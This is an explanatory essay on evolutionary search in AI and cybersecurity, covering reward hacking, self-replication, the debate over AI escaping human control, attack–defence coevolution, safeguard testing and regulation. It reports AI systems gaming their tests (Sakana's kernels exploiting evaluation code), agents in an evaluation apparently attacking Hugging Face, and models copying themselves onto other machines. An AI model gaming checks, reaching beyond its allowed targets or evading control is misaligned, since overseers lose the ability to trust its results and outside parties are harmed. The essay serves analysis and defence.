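Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, was trying to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria made the inputs random, and programs evolved that used their speed-ups only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing. He finally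 succeeded by tracking copying rates in the main environment and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. The programs couldn't plan any of this; fast copiers survived when the test failed to detect them.

The same problem occurs when a language model writes the candidates. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. The company claimed that some were 10 to 100 times as fast as the versions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders couldn't confirm the speed-ups. Sakana AI then admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers. Clark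 (2025) writes in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user had spotted the problem by examining some of the kernels.

Other kernel-writing systems have cheated in similar ways. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that called an existing library instead of doing the calculation, kernels whose new code never ran, and kernels that did nothing but passed because the evaluation code reused memory. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), which introduces a stricter benchmark, describes kernels that passed the older benchmark's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

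### Why selection finds the flaw

Selection keeps the candidates with the highest scores, even if they got them by cheating. Suppose 30 of 30,000 kernels cheat. If the best legitimate kernel is 10 times as fast as the standard version and every cheat appears to be at least 50 times as fast, the 30 top-scoring kernels are all cheats. An operator who instead inspected 30 kernels at random would have a 97 percent chance of finding no cheats.

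The AI CUDA Engineer's public archive contains about 30,000 kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared a newer system with it on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that had passed as correct. If it cheated or only used PyTorch's own functions, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

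A flaw may also be easier to find than a real solution. In the earlier 100-bit example, making three particular changes at once took about 10,000 times as many evaluations as making one. If a real improvement needs three simultaneous changes and a cheat needs one, random variation will almost certainly find the cheat first.

Geneva tested every candidate twice to screen out lucky successes, but repeating a test doesn't catch a candidate that exploits the test itself, which will pass every time. A different test might catch it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* therefore evaluates code on a separate set of tasks that represents the real goal, to find out whether a better score on the agent's own test means better code.

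### When the candidates are attack tools

A cheating kernel wastes computing time and may embarrass its developers, but a cheating attack tool can be more dangerous because the search has to test programs that break into computers by running them on a computer. If a candidate could alter its own score, it would beat every candidate that attacked the intended target. The fitness function also doesn't penalize candidates for leaving the test network unless somebody has designed it to. AISI's agents, for example, took a route through the Zero Energy range that its designers hadn't intended.

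In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them, according to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Evolutionary search did not produce these agents, but a search that used similar agents as candidates would reward any such attack that raised the score.

Cheating can also make a search less dangerous. A candidate that succeeds only by exploiting the test may be useless against a real target, like the evolved requests to Claude Sonnet 4 that fooled only the AI judge. A cheat is harmless only if it affects the score and not the machines around the test.

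Better models may find cheats that weaker ones miss. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) concludes that more capable models exploit their tests in more sophisticated ways, and that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Frequency matters less in an evolutionary search, because one successful cheat can spread through the whole population.

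### Traits that nobody selected for

Even a flawless test can change candidates in ways its designer didn't intend. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt took its place.

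In one version of the market, each token an agent wrote cost 1 unit, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. An agent that wrote the starting average of 309 tokens lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. By the last round, the average had fallen to 160 tokens, but accuracy had also fallen, from 37 to 10 percent. The model gets more answers right when it writes out its working, and the surviving prompts, one of which began "You are a silent calculator", discouraged this.

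Nobody had told the agents, or the model that rewrote their prompts, what the market rewarded. Rewriting the prompts probably didn't cause the fall in accuracy. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, although with only ten runs that rise could have been due to chance. In a market that fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94 percent.

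Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task where they already knew that accuracy and token use were linked, and they tested only one model. In other tasks, the links may be hard to predict. For example, a search that rewarded attack agents for finishing with fewer tokens might drop an instruction to check that each machine belongs to the test network, because the check uses tokens. The market experiment didn't test anything like this, but it shows how a search could remove a safety check without any agent trying to escape.

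### Changing a disguise and inheriting an improvement

People could switch off all of these searches. Software can go on evolving after its release only if it copies itself, the copies differ, and the more successful copies pass on what made them successful.

The polymorphic viruses that Spafford described vary as they copy themselves, but the variation doesn't accumulate. Each copy gets a new disguise, so a virus that happens to evade a detector doesn't pass its disguise on. Malware also improves when its developers release new versions, but in that case people choose the changes.

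Some invented figures show why inheritance matters. Suppose each copy of a virus sends out 20 more and detectors stop 95 percent of them, leaving one survivor on average. Even if the virus changes its disguise every time, its numbers will stay about level. Then suppose one copy acquires a change that its descendants inherit, and detectors stop only 90 percent of them. That copy leaves two survivors on average, those leave four, and after 20 generations there are about a million, unless defenders respond or the virus runs out of machines to infect.

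An inherited improvement has to start as a change to the code, though, and by the earlier estimate only about one copy in 200 would still work after random changes to its machine code. If a language model wrote the changes and half of them worked, working copies would be about 100 times as common.

But the virus would then have to carry the model or have access to one elsewhere. A fairly small model with 14 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 28 gigabytes, which is 7 million times the size of the largest typical virus in Spafford's time. His objection that an evolving virus would be too big therefore still partly holds. Using a model over the internet avoids the size problem, but the company running it could close the account. A virus could also run an open-weight model on some captured machines and send new versions of itself to the rest, though defenders could then concentrate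 on the machines running the model.

### The case that AI could start to evolve

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *PNAS* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that ecosystem scenarios reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even in systems as simple as the artificial-life simulation Tierra.

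Every search in the published experiments on firewalls and software flaws is a breeder scenario, so much of the argument depends on whether breeders could lose control of what they breed. Farmers have kept control of their animals partly because they bred them for traits such as milk or wool, which don't help an animal escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes the researchers' worry that selecting for this ability also makes a system better at deceiving people and escaping control.

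They add that imperfect control selects for whatever gets around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Ofria's experiment showed this on a small scale. AI could also evolve much faster than animals, because a system can pass on what it has learned and design its own improvements instead of relying on chance mutations. It would not need to be more intelligent than people to do harm, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

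### Boudry's objection

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks that AI is nowhere near it. He and Simon Friederich had argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems are domesticated, because companies, customers and regulators select them for obedience and helpfulness. They therefore saw little reason to expect the selfishness that blind natural selection produces in animals.

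Müller and his co-authors cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own source code, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the coding tests that determine which versions survive. He also rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire for control. Developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs are no harder to control than before.

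On this view, an attacker who evolves malware is still a breeder, though a malicious one. Boudry compares the situation with tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, where the harm came from human intentions rather than blind evolution.

His chess example is less reassuring for attack software than for AI in general. Playing better chess gives a program no new way to affect the computer it runs on, but getting past access controls, finding flaws and avoiding detection are the skills an attack tool would need to get out of its operator's network. So the worry about breeding for a trait that weakens control applies more directly to attack tools than to most AI systems, whether or not the tools have anything like a desire to escape.

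Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually "go feral", reproducing in the wild without human supervision, either by accident or because somebody releases them deliberately. He admits that they would be hard to eliminate, but he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. That record is only partly reassuring, because defending against viruses that just change their disguise doesn't show how well defenders would cope with software that inherits improvements.

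### The reply

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that tests may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a system that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has about a 90 percent chance of passing all of 1,000 independent tests, but it would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

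Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected for behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This is true, but it doesn't address rare failures. A dog that bites somebody does limited damage, whereas software that copies itself could repeat a failure on many machines before anyone notices.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including reproduction with inherited variation. Boudry thinks that language models only imitate the deceptive people in their training data, because a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. But in a population like the one in the market experiment, an agent's success determines whether others copy its prompt. If agents could succeed by producing misleading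 test results, selection could favour deception even if the model had no interests of its own.

The remaining disagreement is partly about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm, such as the air pollution deaths that followed from opposition to nuclear power. But he endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, the most dangerous case.

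### What the self-copying experiments leave open

Müller and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that the danger is near. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems it tested could copy themselves, in some cases without explicit instructions. According to Müller and colleagues, the AI systems in *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026) exploited vulnerabilities in other machines to make unauthorised copies of themselves there.

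The second study matters more for malware because it combines copying with breaking in. But Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Exact copying could not lead to evolution by itself, because it adds nothing new. If the copies changed their prompts or tools, researchers would have to follow them for many generations to find out whether useful changes accumulated. They would also have to test whether the copies could keep finding computing power while the machines' owners tried to remove them.

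Other systems have some of the missing ingredients:

| System | What makes the copies | Do useful changes accumulate? | What decides which versions survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymorphic virus | the virus itself | no, each copy gets a new disguise | detectors and the owners of infected machines |
| Geneva's strategies | the search program | yes | a test against the censor, plus penalties that researchers chose |
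| Agents in the simulated market | the researchers' program | yes | market rules that researchers wrote |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | its search program | yes | coding tests that people chose |

The virus is the only system in the table that copies itself onto new machines, and also the only one whose useful changes don't accumulate. The operators of the other three can end the process by stopping one program. They could not do this with an AI system that both copied itself onto new machines and accumulated useful changes.

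### Measuring the danger

The boundary between breeding and an ecosystem is not much use to a regulator who can't tell which side a system is on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties:

- whether a system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist
- how it produces variation
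- what selects among the versions
- what it can reach, such as browsers, cloud computers or robots

They would also have developers keep lineage records, which show the version that each prompt, tool library or modified model came from. A system could be released only if, for instance, it couldn't obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and it passed shutdown tests that its developers had specified in advance.

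The five questions would catch combinations that a test of a single model misses. A coding model may be unable to do anything after it responds to a prompt, while the software around it saves the model's changes, compares the results and starts new copies. But Rana and Singh's thresholds are mostly yes-or-no conditions, and they don't define how much inherited variation or selection would be too much.

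One possible numerical threshold is the average number of surviving copies that each copy leaves, as in the virus example. A population shrinks when this number is below one and grows when it is above one. Researchers could estimate the number on a closed network, but the estimate would depend on how closely the network's defences resembled real ones. They would also have to measure it over many generations, because a system that starts below one could evolve to exceed it. And an attacker breeding malware in secret wouldn't submit it for assessment.

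## What can defenders and regulators do?

Defenders can run the same searches as attackers, often with better feedback, and fix the weaknesses they find before anyone exploits them. They can also build systems that reveal little to an attacker whose attempts fail. But a fix doesn't protect a system until its owner installs it, which often takes months. Regulators are in a weaker position because their main tools apply to individual AI models and much of what a search can do comes from the software around the model.

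### Evolving attacks and defences together

In the Core War experiment, only one side evolved at a time while its opponents stayed fixed. In *coevolution*, two populations evolve in turn, and a candidate's score depends on the opponents it meets. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, describe RIVALS, a framework for coevolving attacks and defences on simulated networks:

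1. The program creates a population of attacks and a population of defences.
2. It installs a defence on the network, starts the network's normal work and launches an attack.
3. It scores the attack by how much work it disrupts and the defence by how much work still gets done. Either score can include a penalty for using resources.
4. It selects and varies the attacks, then the defences, and returns to step 2.

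The results depend on how the program combines scores from several opponents. Suppose two defences let a network complete these percentages of its work:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 90 | 90 | 15 | 65 | 15 |
| Defence B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A search that rewards the average keeps A, although any attacker who discovered its weakness would use attack 3. A more cautious search keeps B. If L(a, d) is the share of work completed under attack a with defence d, it looks for

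**the defence d with the highest value of min L(a, d), taken over all attacks a**

Testing each of 100 attacks against each of 100 defences takes 10,000 simulations per generation. If each simulation takes a minute, a generation costs about $8 at the invented rate of five cents per machine-hour. Testing each candidate against a single opponent costs about 8 cents, but a weak attack may then score well because it met a weak defence.

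Erik Hemberg, Una-May O'Reilly and their colleagues have used RIVALS on three problems. In the first, attackers disable parts of a peer-to-peer network while defenders choose how it routes messages. In the second, malware spreads through a company network that the defenders have divided into sections. Smaller sections slow the malware but also slow the company's own work. In the third, an intruder scans a network for machines to attack, and the defenders show the intruder decoys.

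O'Reilly and colleagues report that the malware search found strong attacks nobody had identified beforehand, and that the decoy search found settings that were significantly better at detecting scans. But the researchers define in advance what each side can do, so a real attacker may have options the simulation leaves out.

Coevolution can also stall. If the defences stop every attack, all the attacks get the same score, so selection can't favour any of them. A population can lose the ability to beat an old opponent once that opponent has disappeared, which is one reason to keep an archive, as the Core War researchers did. Because scores depend on the current opponents, a run has no obvious winner. RIVALS therefore saves candidates from many runs, tests all the saved attacks against all the saved defences, and then ranks them.

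### Repairing programs by evolution

Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs, in 2009. It needs the source code, some tests that the program passes and at least one that it fails because of the fault. It deletes, copies or swaps statements, and favours versions that pass more tests. Two experimental defence systems, Helix and FUZZBUSTER, used GenProg to repair flaws automatically.

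In 2012, Claire Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in real programs for about $8 each. Three years later, Zichao Qi and colleagues checked the repairs and found correct repairs for only two of the 55 bugs. Most of the others amounted to deleting part of what the program did, so the empty list that passed GenProg's sorting tests was not unusual.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

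The AI Cyber Challenge tested systems on both finding and repairing software flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems in the final found 86 percent of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and repaired 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair.

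DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each successful proof of a flaw, repair, assessment of a warning, or set of linked findings as a task, so $152 is not the average cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw found and $8,300 for each one repaired. These per-flaw figures overstate what a single system would spend, because seven teams searched the same code and often found the same flaws. They also exclude the cost of the preceding two years of engineering.

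Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reports that the top two teams spent the most on language models, and that the winner, Team Atlanta, spent $29,400. But Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Several systems crashed or stopped working during the 143-hour final. The researchers, who include Team Atlanta's leader, think a system that reliably combined ordinary fuzzing with a simple repair agent would have finished in the top three.

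They also ran plain fuzzing, a conventional form of evolutionary search, on the same programs without a language model. It found 34 of the 63 flaws that the contest's organisers had planted, in three runs that used 8,906 processor-hours, which would cost about $445 at five cents an hour. The test favoured fuzzing, because they fuzzed only the parts of the programs that they knew contained flaws. Fuzzing did much better on programs written in C, where it found 30 of 40 flaws, than on those in Java, where it found 4 of 23.

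The language models helped most where inputs had to follow a strict format or where the system knew which code had just changed. Of 22 flaws that the contest systems found and plain fuzzing missed, 15 were in tasks that pointed to a recent change. Developers have this information for every change before they release the software.

Some repairs passed every automatic check but were still wrong, a milder form of the problem GenProg had. Zhang and colleagues gave the flaws to two AI repair agents and had experts read the repairs that passed. The experts found that 20 of 53 from Anthropic's Claude Code were wrong, as were 26 of 57 from the other agent. Some of the wrong repairs stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how many times an endless loop could repeat. Others changed what the program did or introduced new bugs.

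The two highest-placed teams did better, with 16 and 21 percent of their repairs wrong. Another team, Shellphish, had no wrong repairs. It fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting it, though it may also have worked on easier flaws.

Checking cost far more than writing. Model fees for the two agents were $120 and $222, while expert review took about one person-week per agent, or about $4,000 each at an assumed rate of $100 an hour.

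### Do defenders gain more?

The strongest reason to expect defenders to gain more from evolutionary search than attackers is that they already have what attackers find hardest to get. They have an exact copy of the target with its real settings, can add markers to the code to get graded feedback, and can fail a million times without being blocked. The owner of a private program may also be the only one with its source code.

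These advantages are smaller for open-source software, which attackers can search just as thoroughly. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, explains that the contest required finalists to publish their systems' code, so attackers can use those tools too. Defenders also have to deal with every serious flaw, because an attacker may need only one.

The effect of defenders' searches also depends on whether they find the same flaws as attackers. By one older estimate, other people rediscover only about 5.7 percent of privately held zero-days each year, so a defender's search would remove few of the flaws an attacker had saved. AI tools may be increasing the overlap. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attacks began before the agreed date for making it public. More overlap would shrink attackers' stocks faster but leave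 less time to repair each flaw.

Publishing a repair creates another problem, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Anthropic has shown that its Mythos Preview model could write exploits for browser flaws within hours of starting from the public repairs. Owners install repairs much more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, a US health research agency, as saying that repairing a vulnerability takes 491 days on average in health care and 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Reducing the time needed to write a repair to 45 minutes therefore makes little difference to a hospital that installs it a year later.

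The best evidence on the overall balance comes from Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It covers evidence up to early November 2026, and other researchers have not yet peer-reviewed it. The team used AI agents to sort through more than 50,000 sources on what AI systems can do, then checked every step of the resulting timeline themselves. They conclude that AI agents could find, confirm and repair real vulnerabilities without human intervention by October 2025. They then looked for effects in public records:

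| Measure | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerability records, January to October | 39,638 (in 2025) | 89,749 |
| Share of records rated high or critical | 46% (in 2025) | 56% (July to October) |
| Median time from report to fix | 96 to 119 days | still in that range |
| Median time from public record to listed attack | 2 to 5 days (since 2022) | still in that range |

The number of known flaws more than doubled, but repairs and attacks came at about the same speed as before. The records that software makers issued for their own products rose 2.8-fold, while those from outside researchers and similar groups rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that owners of code have gained the most so far. But few records name the tool that found the flaw, so nobody knows how much of the increase came from AI.

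The steady repair time offers limited reassurance because it comes from a sample of 1,417 notices from one disclosure programme and counts only flaws that somebody fixed. Reports that makers ignore don't affect the median, and other records show that there are many of these. Outside maintainers had fixed only 5 percent of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent them directly. The share was 94 percent for a Google programme that sent out 87 selected reports. Bulk reports also had a low success rate before language models, but there are now many more of them.

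The figure for attacks has a similar weakness. It covers only flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as attacked within 90 days of their publication, so it misses attacks that nobody noticed. The security company Mandiant, using a different measure, found that the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. It estimated minus 7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch was released. Most of that fall came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

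Lbath's team can't tell whether defenders have kept up with better-equipped attackers or whether attackers haven't yet used these tools on a large scale. The records therefore don't show whether defenders gain more than attackers, but they suggest that defenders gain most when the people who find a flaw can also fix it and get the fix onto users' machines.

### Hiding the score

A defender who can't remove every flaw can still slow the search for one. The simplest way is to return only "blocked" when an attack is stopped. The searches against web application firewalls showed that this helps most when the filter is already strong, because a weak filter lets through more attacks that an attacker can learn from.

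Some products need to show a score, for instance so that customers can adjust their settings. Adding random noise to it makes small improvements harder to see. To pick the better of two candidates with about 98 percent reliability, an attacker has to average roughly

**8 × (size of the noise / true difference in score)²**

tests of each. If the noise is ten times as large as the difference, that is 800 tests instead of one. An evolutionary search can tolerate some wrong choices, so it may manage with fewer.

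Secrecy about the filter mainly harms honest users. Someone whose legitimate request gets blocked won't know what to change, and outside researchers will have a harder time finding the filter's mistakes. Secrecy also offers no protection against an attacker who has a private copy of the filter, and response times or dropped connections may reveal what the error message leaves out.

### Limiting and logging attempts

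Suppose a website allows each internet address 100 blocked requests a day. A search that needs 10,000 failed tests then takes 100 days from one address, but about two and a half hours from 1,000 addresses. The limit therefore slows the search more when it is harder to get another address or account. A service that requires a verified identity can enforce the limit much better than a public website, but its users give up some privacy and convenience.

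Defenders can use logs to recognise the search, as Amich and colleagues' detector did when it caught Geneva after two connections. But on a site with a million daily visitors, a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would flag 100 innocent people a day.

Someone also has to respond to the alarms. AI can do part of that work, but the evidence for this is limited. One vendor reported that 80 percent of its AI system's detections were correct over 120 days. In a test of another approach, AI missed at least 40 percent of the alerts that came from attacks.

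### Adding layers

Layered defenses work best when an attacker can't tell which layer stopped an attempt. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 gets past a filter, and one in 1,000 avoids the monitoring system behind it. If the two are independent and the attacker sees only that an attempt failed, beating both takes a million random tries on average. If the filter returns its own error message, the attacker can tell when a candidate has got past it. The attacker can then get past the filter in about 1,000 tries, keep the parts that worked, and avoid the monitoring system in about 1,000 more.

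In practice, layers are rarely independent. In one benchmark that Lbath's team cites, researchers had a language model write three versions of the same program, hoping that they would fail in different ways. The versions delivered only 43 percent of the benefit that independent ones would have. False alarms also add up, so two layers that each block 1 percent of honest requests together block almost 2 percent.

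Some layers of defense limit what an attacker can do with a flaw instead of stopping the attack. Google's Chrome browser, for example, runs different websites in separate processes. When Google introduced this, reports of flaws that let a website get around the barriers between sites fell from nine to two in six months.

### Leaving less to find

The most thorough way to deprive a search of feedback is to remove the flaws it could find. Many serious flaws come from programs that read or write the wrong part of memory, and some programming languages prevent most such errors automatically. As Google wrote more of Android's new code in these languages, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that were memory errors fell from 76 percent in 2019 to less than 20 percent in 2025.

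Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences and rated it strong only for this one. None of the 15 involves hiding scores or limiting queries, so the case for those measures rests on theory and small experiments. They also found no tests of any of the 15 against an attacker who uses a language model.

Safer languages don't prevent logic errors, and rewriting old programs is slow. Researchers have used language models to translate old code into a safer language, but only for programs of up to a few thousand lines. Removing code that nobody needs can be quicker. In one study, leaving out features that a particular machine didn't use removed 50 to 85 percent of the code that attackers could reach in an operating system's core, but somebody may later need one of those features. Formal verification can rule out some flaws altogether, within the limits of any proof.

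### Testing safeguards against attackers who adapt

People can also use evolutionary search to find ways past the safeguards that stop an AI model from helping with attacks. A company that tests its safeguards only with a fixed list of harmful requests learns how they perform against the first generation of such a search. In the experiment by Riegler and colleagues, a test that ended after the second generation would have measured less than half the final success rate against GPT-4o.

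Testers need to report how many attempts they made and whether later attempts could build on earlier failures. If a safeguard stops 99.9 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting past it at least once, and an attacker who adapts may do better.

They also need to check the content of the results counted as successes. Three automatic graders with stricter rules put the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 between 2 and 12 percent, compared with the original AI judge's 40 percent. A buyer who relied on the original judge and rejected every model against which more than 30 percent of attacks succeeded would have turned down both models without learning that one was much safer.

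Such tests can produce harmful material that testers have to keep secure. A failed search also doesn't rule out success by somebody with more skill or a larger budget.

### Rules that count computing power

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Regulators can estimate the number of operations fairly well, and only the few companies that train the largest models exceed the threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from these companies and to evaluate and, if necessary, restrict their models.

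But a search that improves the harness around a model involves no training. Under 2025 Commission guidance, someone who modifies a model takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Riegler and colleagues point out that building a harness uses no training compute, however much it adds to what the model can do.

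Counting the computing used in the search wouldn't solve the problem. Even if each GPU in AgentFlow's browser search performed 10^15 operations per second, its 32,256 GPU-hours would total about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, or roughly one eightieth of the EU threshold. A company that keeps four such GPUs busy for a year uses more computing than that search did. Any threshold low enough to catch AgentFlow would also catch much ordinary business computing, and it would still miss a campaign as small as EVOHUNT's. Rana and Singh's proposed thresholds for evolvable AI avoid this problem because they concern what a system can do and what it can reach.

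### Export controls

In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, added controls on products related to "intrusion software". The controls cover products specially designed to generate, deliver or control software that gets past a computer's protections and then takes data or runs its own instructions. They would probably cover a program built to evolve such software. They would not cover a general tool like OpenEvolve, because it wasn't specially designed for that purpose and the controls generally exempt freely available software.

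Security researchers objected that the rules could stop them from sharing information about flaws across borders, and in 2017 the countries added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The controls may still make it harder for companies to sell attack tools to abusive governments, but they do little to stop an attacker who runs a search at home with published code.

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the order was a response to a way around those safeguards that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Defenders make the same request every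 day, so it is hard to block attackers without also blocking the people who repair software.

### Should governments restrict the model or the system?

Riegler and his co-authors cite this episode to argue that restricting models is necessary but not enough. They say the government acted against two models but based its decision on a finding about a model with a particular prompt and task. Nobody had an agreed way to measure how much the trick added to what other public models could already do. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4, on which a trick scores 0 if publicly available tools achieve the same result with similar effort.

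Their other evidence is AgentFlow's browser search and their own planted-flaw experiment, in which most of the ability came from the harness. They conclude that whoever assembles the harness should have to assess what the whole system can do. EU law already makes manufacturers responsible for the security of products they build from other people's components, but it has no clear category for someone who builds a harness and uses it internally.

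The planted-flaw experiment only weakly supports a general rule, because it used one small program and the researchers had adjusted their system to it over five versions. They also acknowledge that they didn't vary the size of the model. AISI's Zero Energy results suggest that the model can matter a great deal, because the agents there had to build or repair their own tools and only the newer models succeeded. A strong enough model may need little help from a harness, which makes access to the model more important.

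There are also practical reasons to restrict models. Criminals won't assess their own harnesses, so Riegler's proposed duty would bind only evaluators, buyers and companies that publish capability figures. Building a good harness takes expertise that many attackers lack. A developer's tests show only the minimum a model can do, because someone with a better harness may get more out of it. If the developer can't know the upper limit, it makes sense to limit access before release, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

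Riegler's team accept most of this but doubt that restrictions buy much time. Anthropic announced restricted access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. By 30 April, AISI had reported that another developer's model did about as well as Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking tasks. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came out about four months after selected partners got access to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, it produced working browser exploits in 12 percent of attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos Preview.

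Four months is about 120 days. The software makers in Lbath's sample took a median of 96 to 119 days to release a fix, so if a trusted partner reported a flaw on the first day, users would typically have between one and 24 days to install the fix before attackers got a comparable model. A restriction of that length would help a company far more if it can find, fix and update its own software within a week.
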